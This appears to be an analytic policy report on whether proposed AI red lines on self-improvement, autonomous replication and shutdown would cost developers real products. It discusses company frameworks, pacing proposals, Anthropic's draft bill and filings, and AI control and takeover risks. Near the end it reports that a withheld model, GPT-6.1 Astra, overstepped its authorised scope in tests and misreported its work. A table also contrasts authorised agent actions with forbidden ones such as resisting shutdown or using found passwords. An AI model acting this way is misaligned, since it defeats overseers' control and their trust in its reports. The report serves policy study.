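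Seven outside experts graded the companies. Axios notes that several are prominent critics of the industry, and the institute has long campaigned for strong action on catastrophic risk. Its finding on Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless matches the companies' own texts, although OpenAI's clause has stricter conditions than the summary suggests. The finding on Google DeepMind and Meta depends more on the reviewers' judgement. Although these two companies came to promise less about when they would stop, their frameworks also came to cover more dangers. The institute credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used inside the company, and Meta with adding provisions on loss of control.

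Any reasons the companies gave that relate to cost were about rivals. In their explanations, neither Anthropic nor OpenAI even named a product it would lose, and the index lists no such claim by Google DeepMind or Meta.

### Employees and companies on the open letters

The Seoul commitments and the frameworks show what companies were willing to promise under their own names. Open letters are harder to interpret because employees may sign them as individuals, as people from frontier developers did with the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* in September 2025. These signatories are well placed to know whether a limit on replication or help with weapons would end a useful product, and some may own shares that would lose value if it did. But they cannot commit their employers, and the call contained no particular red line for them to accept.

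A statement on superintelligence followed in October 2025, calling for a prohibition on developing AI systems that would surpass people at essentially all cognitive tasks until there was broad scientific consensus that this could be done safely and strong public support. The Future of Life Institute now counts endorsement of the statement among the 37 indicators in its index. The prohibition would restrict companies much more than a ban on unauthorised copying. Axios quotes a release from the institute in which its chair, Max Tegmark, said that companies "continue racing" to build superintelligence, so the prohibition would stop work they are already doing.

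A company could therefore try to present it as a named loss. Citing "superintelligence" would not be enough, since the word describes a system's ability but not its use. The company would have to identify a use, such as designing a particular type of drug, and explain why a less capable or more specialised system could not do the same work.

In 2026 the largest developers became more open to slowing down under certain conditions. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. All three wanted companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time and on terms others could verify. None offered to stop first or defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

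The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, took a similar position. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, also signed. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies.

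The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They were responding to the prospect of AI systems that design their successors faster than people can understand or control them. They do not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" and that the companies were looking for the option to pause.

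The endorsements suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI could accept a slower pace if everyone had to keep to it. The experts Nolan consulted gave the usual reason for not slowing down alone, that a company might lose ground to less cautious rivals. Signing such a letter requires very little of a company, though, so the endorsements don't amount to acceptance of a red line.

### Amodei's essay and the answers to it

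In September 2026 Amodei made a more detailed proposal in an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed giving outside evaluators lasting access to frontier developers, much like that of employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever others did. He also wanted the leading developers to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from democratic governments. He then discussed agreements with authoritarian governments, including China's. He ranked the weapons red line near the top of these international agreements, according to the Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

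| Possible agreement, from most to least feasible | How it compares with the proposed red lines |
|---|---|
| A ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as producing biological weapons | Close to the red line on weapons |
| Tests before release for cyber and biological risks, possibly through a global standards body | A way to check models, with no particular behaviour forbidden |
| A "speed limit" on AI systems that build improved versions of themselves | Weaker than the red line on self-improvement, because it limits the rate and does not demand human approval |
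| A substantial slowdown or pause in AI development as a whole | Much broader than any of the red lines |

The ranking covers what governments might agree to, so it does not directly measure cost to companies. But it fits the pattern in Anthropic's own policy. Under competitive pressure, the company kept its weapons safeguards and dropped its promise to pause.

Amodei also wrote that the speed limit, which would slow self-improvement from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast", "gives up relatively little strategic advantage" and could greatly improve safety. He compared it to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each country with a deterrent. His own company would bear part of any competitive loss. His estimate assumes that the other side slows down too. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) note that Amodei considered the more ambitious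 global agreements unlikely, and that he thought the perceived need to stay ahead of China limited how far democracies could slow down.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed to match the promise on outside evaluators. He was also more direct about cost, writing on X that progress should be slower than it could be and that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". (A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.) Altman was describing compliance costs and delay, but he gave no figures and mentioned no product. He added that slowing down "will be well worth this cost". That conclusion deserves some weight because it does not help a company that wants milder rules, though Altman had another motive, since OpenAI had been under pressure over the Hugging Face incident for weeks.

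The other replies were brief. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind approved of the direction but thought the details needed work. Some others in the industry argued that companies did not need to slow down, but should get their engineering right and have independent evaluators question them. As reported, none of these respondents named a product that a slower pace would prevent.

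Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, objected for a different reason, warning that a few powerful companies in one country would agree on standards and on how fast the technology should advance. Amodei had suggested that the US government exempt frontier developers from some antitrust rules so that they could coordinate, and Gomez did not want "a small group of commercially aligned companies" to write the rules under such an exemption. His concern was also about competition, but he feared that the companies bound by a rule would shape it to suit themselves, rather than that they would lose to companies no rule bound, as Anthropic did.

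Rosenbacke and colleagues explain that even willing companies find it hard to stop, because a company that paused alone could lose years of work and its place at the frontier, and would still have to honour contracts for computing power. They cite an estimate by the news site The Information that Anthropic signed agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026. That figure suggests how expensive a long delay might be, but it does not measure the cost of a red line, because a company could use the same computers to train and run models that comply.

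Companies have accepted some behavioural limits for their own models. On 14 September 2026 Microsoft AI published a draft code of conduct under which its models must never resist correction or shutdown, expand their scope without authorisation, adopt goals that nobody gave them, or hide their reasoning from human auditors. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Anthropic's published rules also forbid its models to resist being shut down. An agent that copied itself to another company's server without permission would almost certainly break Microsoft's rule about scope. A company that voluntarily adopts such a rule probably does not expect to sell anything that has to break it. The rule would be more demanding if a regulator required Microsoft to prove that its models always obeyed it.

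### Anthropic's draft bill

Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* summarises an October 2026 Politico report that Anthropic had drafted a bill for Congress. The bill would let the federal government block the release of an AI model or shut down one already in use, but only if there were an imminent risk of at least $1 billion in financial damage, or of death or serious injury to at least 50 people. The risk would also have to involve a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

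Evaluators working under the Commerce Department would decide whether a model met these conditions. Only that department could then bring a case, and only federal judges in the District of Columbia could order a halt. Anthropic confirmed that the bill reflected proposals it had promoted since June and called them "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

The bill is a rare example of a frontier developer writing a legal limit that could take its own products off the market. Its threshold is much lower than OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, which is the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The bill would also partly address Anthropic's concern about being bound alone, because it would apply to every developer in the country, though not to foreign rivals.

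Anthropic's bill differs from the scientists' red lines mainly in who has to prove what. The Beijing statement would require a developer to show that its system will not cross a line, while the bill would require the government to show that the danger is imminent. If nobody could tell whether a new model would escape given the chance, the scientists' rule would keep it off the market, but the bill would let the company sell it. As Truthout describes it, the bill also treats self-improvement as a ground for a halt only if it leads to one of the three listed dangers. Anthropic's support for the bill therefore suggests that it does not expect its legitimate products to pose an imminent danger of this kind, but is much weaker evidence of what a strict demand for proof would cost.

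Truthout criticised the bill for its narrow conditions and for allowing only one department to bring a case. It also saw a conflict of interest, because AI companies could end up paying the evaluators' salaries. This objection is serious because the whole procedure depends on the evaluators' findings. The article also quotes two critics who spoke before the bill became public. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology said that only robust measures that change companies' incentives would deal with the coming risks. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher, called for governments to protect people from "out-of-control AI".

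According to Truthout's article, the threshold of fifty people applies to the harm a model threatens to cause, though the headline could mislead readers into thinking that fifty people would have to die before a court could act. The government's harder problem would be proving an imminent danger before anyone had been hurt.

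## Self-improvement and the automation of AI research

The red line on self-improvement comes closest, of those proposed, to banning something frontier developers openly want. OpenAI has set a date for building an automated AI researcher, and Anthropic publishes figures on how much of its research its own models do. If any red line would keep these companies from building a valuable product, this one is a good candidate. But people use "self-improvement" for several ways of working, and the proposed ban would forbid only the most extreme.

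### Three degrees of automation

In the mildest form of automation, AI helps human researchers. An engineer decides what to build, a model writes most of the code, and the engineer checks it before it is used. With more automation, AI leads the research under human supervision. People choose the problem and can stop the work, but the model proposes the experiments, runs them and decides what to try next. In full recursive self-improvement, a model designs and trains its successor with no human involvement, and the successor then does the same.

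A ban on AI systems improving themselves "without explicit human approval" would forbid full recursive self-improvement, in which no human approves the changes. It would still allow AI to lead the research if a person approved the resulting improvements, as a supervisor normally would. The Beijing wording is stricter because it also requires human assistance.

| Way of working | Rule that requires human approval | Beijing wording (approval and assistance) |
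|---|---|---|
| AI helps human researchers | Allowed | Allowed |
| AI leads the research and people supervise | Allowed if someone approves the improvement | Allowed if supervision counts as assistance |
| A person approves the project and AI does all the work | Allowed | Forbidden |
| AI builds its successor with no human involvement | Forbidden | Forbidden |

The entry for supervised research under the Beijing wording is the doubtful one. A supervisor who picks the problem and writes the scoring rules has clearly assisted, but one who only reads a one-page weekly summary may not have.

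### What the companies say they are building

In *Research acceleration*, a September 2026 post, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The intern stays within the ban because, in OpenAI's words, "people still set our research priorities". The later system might break the ban, but not necessarily, because a system could do all of a researcher's work and still wait for a person to approve the next training run.

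Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, reports that Claude, the company's family of models, wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase in May, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Favaro and Clark call this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because it counts lines and ignores their quality. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent guessed that AI had multiplied their output by about four, which the company suspects is also somewhat high.

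In all of those examples, AI helps human researchers. Anthropic's best example of research led by AI is an experiment from April 2026, in which Claude agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the agents designed every experiment. The result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

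In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The figure covers work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings.

How much the researchers contribute is harder to measure, but Anthropic tried. It collected 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed its models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the researcher or the model had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of the time, and by April 2026 the figure was 64%. On 127 other occasions, when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. A Claude model is not an ideal judge of other Claude models,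 but the result suggests that in the spring of 2026 a company that removed its researchers would often have made its research worse. In that case, a rule that kept them involved would have done the company very little harm, though that may change quickly.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, METR estimated that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and its researchers believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Google's Logan Kilpatrick spoke more vaguely in September of "early signs of recursive self-improvement". In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028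 at more than 60%.

Fortune (2026) pointed out that Anthropic, valued at almost $1 trillion, published its figures just as it was preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in that position benefits if people believe its technology is speeding up, so the caveats that Favaro and Clark attached to their own numbers deserve more attention than the numbers usually get.

Neither company presents automated research mainly as a product. Anthropic sells Claude, which customers can use to write code much as Anthropic's engineers do, but it does not sell the whole arrangement in which Claude works on Anthropic's own code and computers to produce the next Claude. OpenAI likewise describes its intern in terms of its work on OpenAI's own research. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked researchers what companies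 would do with a model that could meaningfully speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep it to themselves and a fifth expected a public release. The most common reason for keeping it private was that selling such a model would help competitors. Another was that computing power is scarce and may earn more if used inside the company. One researcher guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million in researchers' salaries.

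Others expected companies to sell such tools because they need revenue to satisfy investors, and this may yet prove right. For now, though, a red line on self-improvement would take away an internal tool, and it would affect customers only through the models the tool would have helped build.

### Anthropic's filing

Anthropic also had to describe these plans to investors. It submitted its registration statement (S-1) confidentially to the SEC on 1 June 2026, published it on 26 October and amended it on 2 November, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*. If a company believes its business depends on AI building AI, its future shareholders would want to learn that from its S-1.

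On one reading, Anthropic did tell them so. thezvi, who closely read the parts he thought relevant, concluded that the "core business plan" is "closing the loop", by which he means recursive self-improvement, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. This is his summary, not Anthropic's wording. As he states it, the claim meets none of the four tests for a named loss. Closing the loop is a way of building products, not a product. The claim contains no rule whose wording could be examined and no reason customers would refuse a Claude whose development people had approved at each stage. It also contains no figure, although Anthropic gave figures for much else, including $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of 2026 and, in the amended version, $895.4 billion of contractual obligations.

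The remaining claim is one of competitive loss. It also bears on how sincerely Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown, which Favaro and Clark backed in June. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think their paper was "a genuine call to slow down". Thezvi's reading of the business plan gives his doubt some support.

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a hostile commentary, quotes the risk factors in Anthropic's filing. The company warned that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and could cost it revenue. It also disclosed that it had recently delayed pretraining (the initial stage of training) of a new base model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights from theft. The disclosure is more specific than the warning because it refers to a particular model, though not by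 name, and gives a length of time, but it describes a delay that Anthropic chose rather than one required by a rule.

According to CBS News, Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that models built by earlier models could inherit flaws that would be "difficult to detect or remediate", and that new models might follow each other too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them. In an amended version, reported by TechCrunch and relayed in UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, the company said it might soon reach its own threshold for "sharply accelerated AI-driven progress". It said that no current model had done so as far as it could tell, but that it had not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately in the past. It also said that it did not currently expect to be able to use Claude safely to design and create new frontier models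 fully autonomously, without meaningful human oversight or understanding. It was considering a change to its Responsible Scaling Policy to preserve human control.

How much the red line would disrupt Anthropic's plan depends on what "closing the loop" means in that statement. If it means full autonomy, the plan depends on something Anthropic does not yet expect to be able to do safely. If it means heavily automated research that people still oversee and understand, a rule requiring human approval would leave the plan largely intact. Favaro and Clark use the phrase for a future in which agents can build and train models themselves, which fits either meaning.

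Neither set of warnings shows what Anthropic thinks is likely, since warning both that it may automate too slowly and that it may automate too fast protects the company whichever happens. thezvi also thought the company played down both the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, which would be natural in a document meant to sell shares. That makes the statement about autonomous model-building a little more credible, since such a statement is not an obvious selling point.

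### The November essay and the waiting period

Amodei (2026) set out five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, eleven days after the shares began trading. Three would require developers to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The other two would set speed limits "to prevent full recursive self-improvement" and pace frontier AI development more generally. He still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he expects benefits in medicine and science.

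He was blunter about full recursive self-improvement. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes him calling it "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". He said that AI could not yet do it but might be able to in the near future. He heads Anthropic, which is automating its own research, and his view is hard to reconcile with the idea that a ban on full recursive self-improvement would deprive the company of something it ought to sell.

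Amodei proposes a waiting period. For 14 days after Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, its staff may not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Safety, alignment and security work are exempt. People use the time to study the new model. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps a nuclear reaction from running out of control.

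A waiting period sets research back much less than a pause of the same length, because researchers can keep working with the previous model. If a hypothetical new model would speed up research by 20%, a company that waited 90 days to use it would do 90 days' worth of work at the old pace instead of 108, losing 18 days' worth. If the model would double the pace, the company would lose 90 days' worth, which it could make up in 45 days after the wait. The wait therefore holds research back more when a new model would speed it up more, which is desirable in a rule meant to keep self-improvement under control.

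A waiting period alone is weaker than the scientists' red line because it does not require anyone to approve what the model does next. A law could require both a waiting period and approval.

Others in the industry criticized the proposal. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, said that Amodei had thought hard about how to control AI but not at all about how to control the officials who would hold the switch. He also argued that regulating laboratories with armies of lawyers lets them write the rules and shut others out. This second objection may have some merit, since a company can support a limit because it hurts rivals more. But Le Pogam's complaint is about power, and in the remarks Freedom Bunker reports, he did not identify anything that Argil or anyone else would have to stop selling.

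### What six weeks cost

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he said that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision. He said the company had used the time to find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its systems, and would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better.

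Amodei called six weeks "very substantial". A rough calculation helps to show in what sense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, maintains an index that combines many tests of AI models into one score. In September 2026 it put the growth of the best score at about 14 points a year. At that rate, six weeks are worth

14 × 6/52 ≈ 1.6 points.

Models hold the lead for a median of about seven weeks, so a six-week delay equals about 86% of that time.

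This rough estimate assumes that Anthropic improves at the same rate as the overall frontier and that a late start to pretraining delays the finished model by the same amount. Either assumption could be wrong, because the company can improve its existing models in the meantime or catch up later. Better security might also save time by preventing a theft or an accident.

Even so, the two results show why the same delay could matter much more to a developer than to its customers. Few customers would notice a difference of 1.6 points, but a developer that hoped to lead the field could lose most of its time in first place. If all developers waited six weeks together, their order would probably stay much the same, and the world would have slightly weaker models for six weeks. Amodei made his own comparison with the gaps between competitors. He said that American developers are rarely more than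 a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of that lead over China, and a law binding only American companies would put the lead at some risk.

Outsiders cannot check the delay because, as Tech Trenches points out, nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date and Anthropic decides when its security is good enough. The commentator still believes that the company postponed something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. He also contrasts the announcement with an earlier and longer delay. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held back a model called Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is about the closest the company has come to quantifying what it lost by being cautious with a named product. The claimed loss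 is from delay, since customers eventually got Mythos.

Anthropic's shares closed at $106.45 on the day of the essay, up 15.9%, as WPXI reports. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) mentioned both the jump and the delay in its headline. But the rise is poor evidence that investors thought the delay would cost the company nothing. MSCI, which compiles stock market indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, so funds that track them had to buy the shares whatever they thought of the essay. In early trading the shares had risen only about 8%. Anyone who had read the S-1 five weeks before already knew about the delay.

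The stock was also new and unsettled, and had dipped below its initial price of $83 the previous week. Even the part of the rise that the essay did cause might reflect investors' hope for a law that would slow Anthropic's rivals. A voluntary six-week delay is also far smaller than a permanent ban, so even without these complications, the market's reaction would be little evidence of how investors would respond to a red line.

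### What AI researchers told interviewers

Executives and filings give the companies' official positions. To find out what researchers think when nobody can identify them, Field and colleagues invited 182 people and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier developers (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic) and four used to work at one. Nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked everyone about red lines for automated research. They also had an optional question about a treaty barring AI systems from copying or improving themselves autonomously, and they read some participants the Beijing sentence.

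Twenty of the 25 counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about red lines. Most of the objections Field and colleagues quote come from people with experience at frontier developers. One current employee thought verifying compliance would be "a nightmare". A former employee thought fixed lines were too rigid for a technology that changes so fast. None of the identified objectors was an academic, but one was a forecaster at a nonprofit, who said that the more concrete a line is, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it.

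These quotations suggest that views differ by affiliation, but they cannot show by how much, because interviewers choose quotations to illustrate arguments. The academics were also more doubtful that AI would ever improve itself explosively, and people who doubt that have less reason to care about a red line against it. The sample was not random, and the first author alone devised the categories for sorting the answers, though Claude helped assign people to some of them.

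A former employee of a frontier developer warned that red lines drawn too early could handicap beneficial development, and that lines drawn too late would be useless. A current employee argued that the world might reach a threshold such as automated AI research and find that it was "not that big of a deal", in which case a ban would have thrown away future progress for nothing. This is a serious argument against a permanent line, but a weaker one against a line that governments could lift once they had learned more. Both researchers were anonymous, which makes it more likely that they meant what they said. As quoted, they described a general loss of innovation and named no product that a red line would prevent. The interviewers' prepared questions did not ask for one, so the lack of an example doesn't show that they had none.

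Several of the sceptics preferred transparency. They wanted companies to report how far they had automated their research and to let outsiders see more of the models they use internally. These measures would mostly add compliance costs.

### The case that this line costs a product

Nobody in the industry seems to have set out in full the argument that a red line on self-improvement would cost the public a real product. Its parts are scattered through what companies and researchers have said, and it needs something like these steps:

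1. Some valuable product will be within reach only if AI systems build their own successors.
2. They could not build it under a rule that requires human approval, or not soon enough to be of use.
3. The developer could show that the product was safe enough to sell.
4. So the rule would cost the public a legitimate product.

The first premise is appealing because of hopes for medicine. Anthropic expects systems that can automate AI research to have skills that carry over to the rest of science, and mentions more productive clinical trials of lifesaving drugs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made similar points in a December 2025 interview with *The Guardian*, which Antena 3's *Anthropic avertizează că ne apropiem rapid de un moment critic pentru omenire* relays in Romanian. In his best case, AI would speed up biomedical research and improve health and cybersecurity. He also said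 that letting AI systems train themselves is, in a sense, the ultimate risk, because it means letting them act on their own.

These are benefits of very capable AI, however it is developed. Anyone defending the premise would have to explain why engineers working with AI could not reach the same capability. Favaro and Clark imagine companies of 100 people doing the work of 10,000 or 100,000 even in a future where people still set the direction and judge the results.

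The usual reply to the argument is aimed at the second premise. A person can approve a training run in an afternoon, the reply goes, so the rule preserves almost all the value of automation. That is roughly right today, but it may not stay right. Favaro and Clark report that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and they explain it by Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up part of a process. If people do a share *h* of the work at their old speed and AI does the rest *s* times faster, the whole process runs

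1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

times faster. Say that people keep 5% of the work. If AI does the remainder 10 times faster, the whole goes about 7 times faster, and most of the gain survives. If AI does it 100 times faster, the whole goes only about 17 times faster, and the people have cost the company most of the speed it could have had. If they keep only half of one per cent, which may be closer to what bare approval requires, the figure is about 67.

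So human approval can cause significant delay, but only once AI research runs very fast. That delay may hardly matter for a medicine. Favaro and Clark themselves say that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use. Suppose that approval takes two weeks for each new model, and that the drug needs a model ten generations on. The drug would arrive 20 weeks late, after trials that probably took years. Some patients would suffer during those 20 weeks, which is a real harm, but they would still get the drug.

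The second premise seems more plausible if managers must understand the designs they approve. Signing a form without understanding the design would put almost no burden on the company, but it would also do almost nothing for safety. If a manager must understand the design, and AI systems come to design successors that no person can understand, she could never honestly approve one. The company would then permanently lose that successor and anything only it could do.

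But this weakens the third premise, because the more firmly someone insists that people could not have approved the system, the harder it is to maintain that it was fit to sell. A developer would struggle to show that a design is safe if no person understands it, and Anthropic has told its investors that it does not currently expect to manage without human oversight or understanding.

The one way to hold both premises is to suppose that AI systems might produce a proof of safety that people could check without understanding the whole design, much as an auditor can check a company's accounts without knowing how to run its factories. Favaro and Clark hope that people and AI will together build systems to verify what AI produces, but nobody has such a proof for a frontier model. With one, a person could give informed approval, and the Global Call's wording would allow the product. The Beijing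 wording might still forbid it if checking the proof did not count as "assistance". A company with such a product would have a good case for amending that word, but a much weaker case for abandoning the red line.

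## Autonomous agents, replication and shutdown

AI agents already work for hours with little supervision, and customers pay for that autonomy. The red lines on loss of control would forbid agents from copying themselves, gaining unauthorized access or resisting shutdown. If agents had to do any of these things to be useful, the red lines would deprive developers of one of their most valuable products.

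### What customers buy

Two terms from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, help to distinguish useful autonomy from dangerous autonomy. An agent's *affordances* are the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, such as an internet connection. Its *permissions* are what people have authorised it to do with those affordances.

Suppose a retailer asks an agent to move its customer records from an old database to a new one overnight, and gives it the passwords to both. The agent plans the move, finds that a third of the records are in an outdated format, writes a program to convert them and tries again when the program fails. It works with a great deal of autonomy, since nobody is watching, but it stays within its permissions. Then it comes across an old file containing an administrator's password that would let it finish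 sooner. The agent now has an affordance without a permission, and if it uses the password, it gains access that nobody gave it.

| What a customer might pay for | The forbidden counterpart |
|---|---|
| Working all night without asking questions | Carrying on after someone has told it to stop |
| Starting twenty more copies, within a limit the customer set | Copying itself to a computer that nobody assigned to it |
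| Logging in with passwords the customer supplied | Logging in with passwords it happened to find |
| Restarting by itself after a crash | Restarting by itself after someone shut it down |

The technical steps in each row are much the same, and the difference is whether someone authorised them. How long an agent works is therefore a poor guide to whether it has crossed a red line, since it could cross one within a minute or work for a week without coming close.

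But customers also pay for persistence, because an agent that gives up at every obstacle isn't worth much. Stix and colleagues recommend giving an agent only the permissions its task requires, and weighing the benefits of any further permissions against the risks of reduced oversight. Under that policy, the retailer's agent would sometimes stop at three in the morning and wait until an employee was available, so the new database would be ready at noon instead of six. The retailer would be annoyed by the delay but could still use the agent.

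According to Fast Company Middle East, OpenAI runs automatic checks on GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. The checks can stop activity that looks unauthorised, and OpenAI has acknowledged that they can also pause legitimate work. This is a mild form of restricted access, and the company named no task that the checks had made impossible.

A loosely worded rule could cost far more. Stix and colleagues quote a US Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal whose definition of loss of control includes a system that "operates beyond the scope intended" by the people who designed or run it. Read literally, that covers an agent that tidies a spreadsheet nobody asked it to touch. The bill would only require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely such events are. But if lawmakers copied the definition into a prohibition, developers could fairly complain that it threatened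 every agent they sell. Stix and colleagues would classify a small overstep as, at most, a "deviation", their term for an event that does some harm but is relatively easy to contain.

### What developers have said about replication and shutdown

No frontier developer seems to have said publicly that it would lose a product if autonomous replication were banned, or to have named a product it would lose if it had to make sure its systems could be shut down. When Anthropic and OpenAI relaxed their own thresholds on replication, they gave reasons related to risk and evidence.

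The European Union's Code of Practice covers loss of control, which gave companies an obvious chance to object that its provisions on the subject would take a product off the market. Some companies refused to sign the Code, but none seems to have made that objection. This is weak evidence about red lines, since the Code is not a prohibition.

Microsoft AI's draft code of conduct, with its rules on shutdown and scope, is closer to a red line. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026), the code takes precedence over instructions from users and from operators (the organisations that run services on a model). Both can customise a model's behaviour, but neither can override the rules on human control. Microsoft would therefore have to turn down a business that offered to pay extra for an agent that ignored shutdown orders.

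Microsoft seems to expect some tension between safety and speed. In its request for public comments, it asked how to "continue to accelerate progress" while keeping "healthy and necessary safety constraints", and called this perhaps the most important question of all, as quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. It did not identify anything the constraints would prevent. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, told Reuters that it was a good time for everybody to "take a breath", according to The Indian Express' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*.

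The requirement most likely to burden Microsoft may instead be that its models communicate in ways people can understand. Fast Company Middle East reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said it was natural for large models to provide less information about their work in plain language as they become more capable, and that OpenAI needed new methods to make them more "verbose". If he is right, a developer that insists on readable explanations might have to accept a slower model or one that is more expensive to run. But he described this as a problem to solve, not a reason to drop the requirement.

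Microsoft's draft has not been tested either, so the company may not yet know what following it would involve. It had not trained any model on the draft by September, and it planned to publish a revised version late in 2026 to guide model development from 2027.

A model that anyone can download is the best candidate for a product that a shutdown duty would forbid, because the developer can switch off its own servers but not the copies on other people's. This problem came up over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had argued in *Fortune* the month before that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if someone could switch it off. She named both a type of product and the requirement that threatens it, which makes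 her objection more useful than most. But the bill's final text largely answers it, because the duty applied only to copies under the developer's control.

The Global Call gives the example of a ban on systems that people cannot immediately terminate, which could raise the problem again. Open models could remain available if the ban only requires that whoever runs a copy can turn it off, but nobody could release a model openly if one organisation must be able to turn off every copy.

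For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, a shutdown duty would mostly take staff time. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control (whether anyone can stop a system) from institutional control (whether a particular person has the information, authority, independence and time to decide to stop it). They approve of Microsoft's rule but point out that it leaves open who controls the off switch. They also regard a power to stop a system as "a claim, not a fact" until someone has used or tested it. A company that took this seriously would need senior people on call and would have to interrupt working systems now and then to check that it could. Those are compliance costs, and the company could meet them without withdrawing a product.

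### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has come closer than any other developer to losing a product because of an agent's behaviour. On 28 September 2026 it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. It had designed the model to handle more complex tasks with less human help, and expected to put it into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex, as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

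Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and telling users what work it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that in tests the model sometimes went ahead with a project without asking for permission, relied on external tools when it was unsafe to do so, or gave a false account of what it had and had not done.

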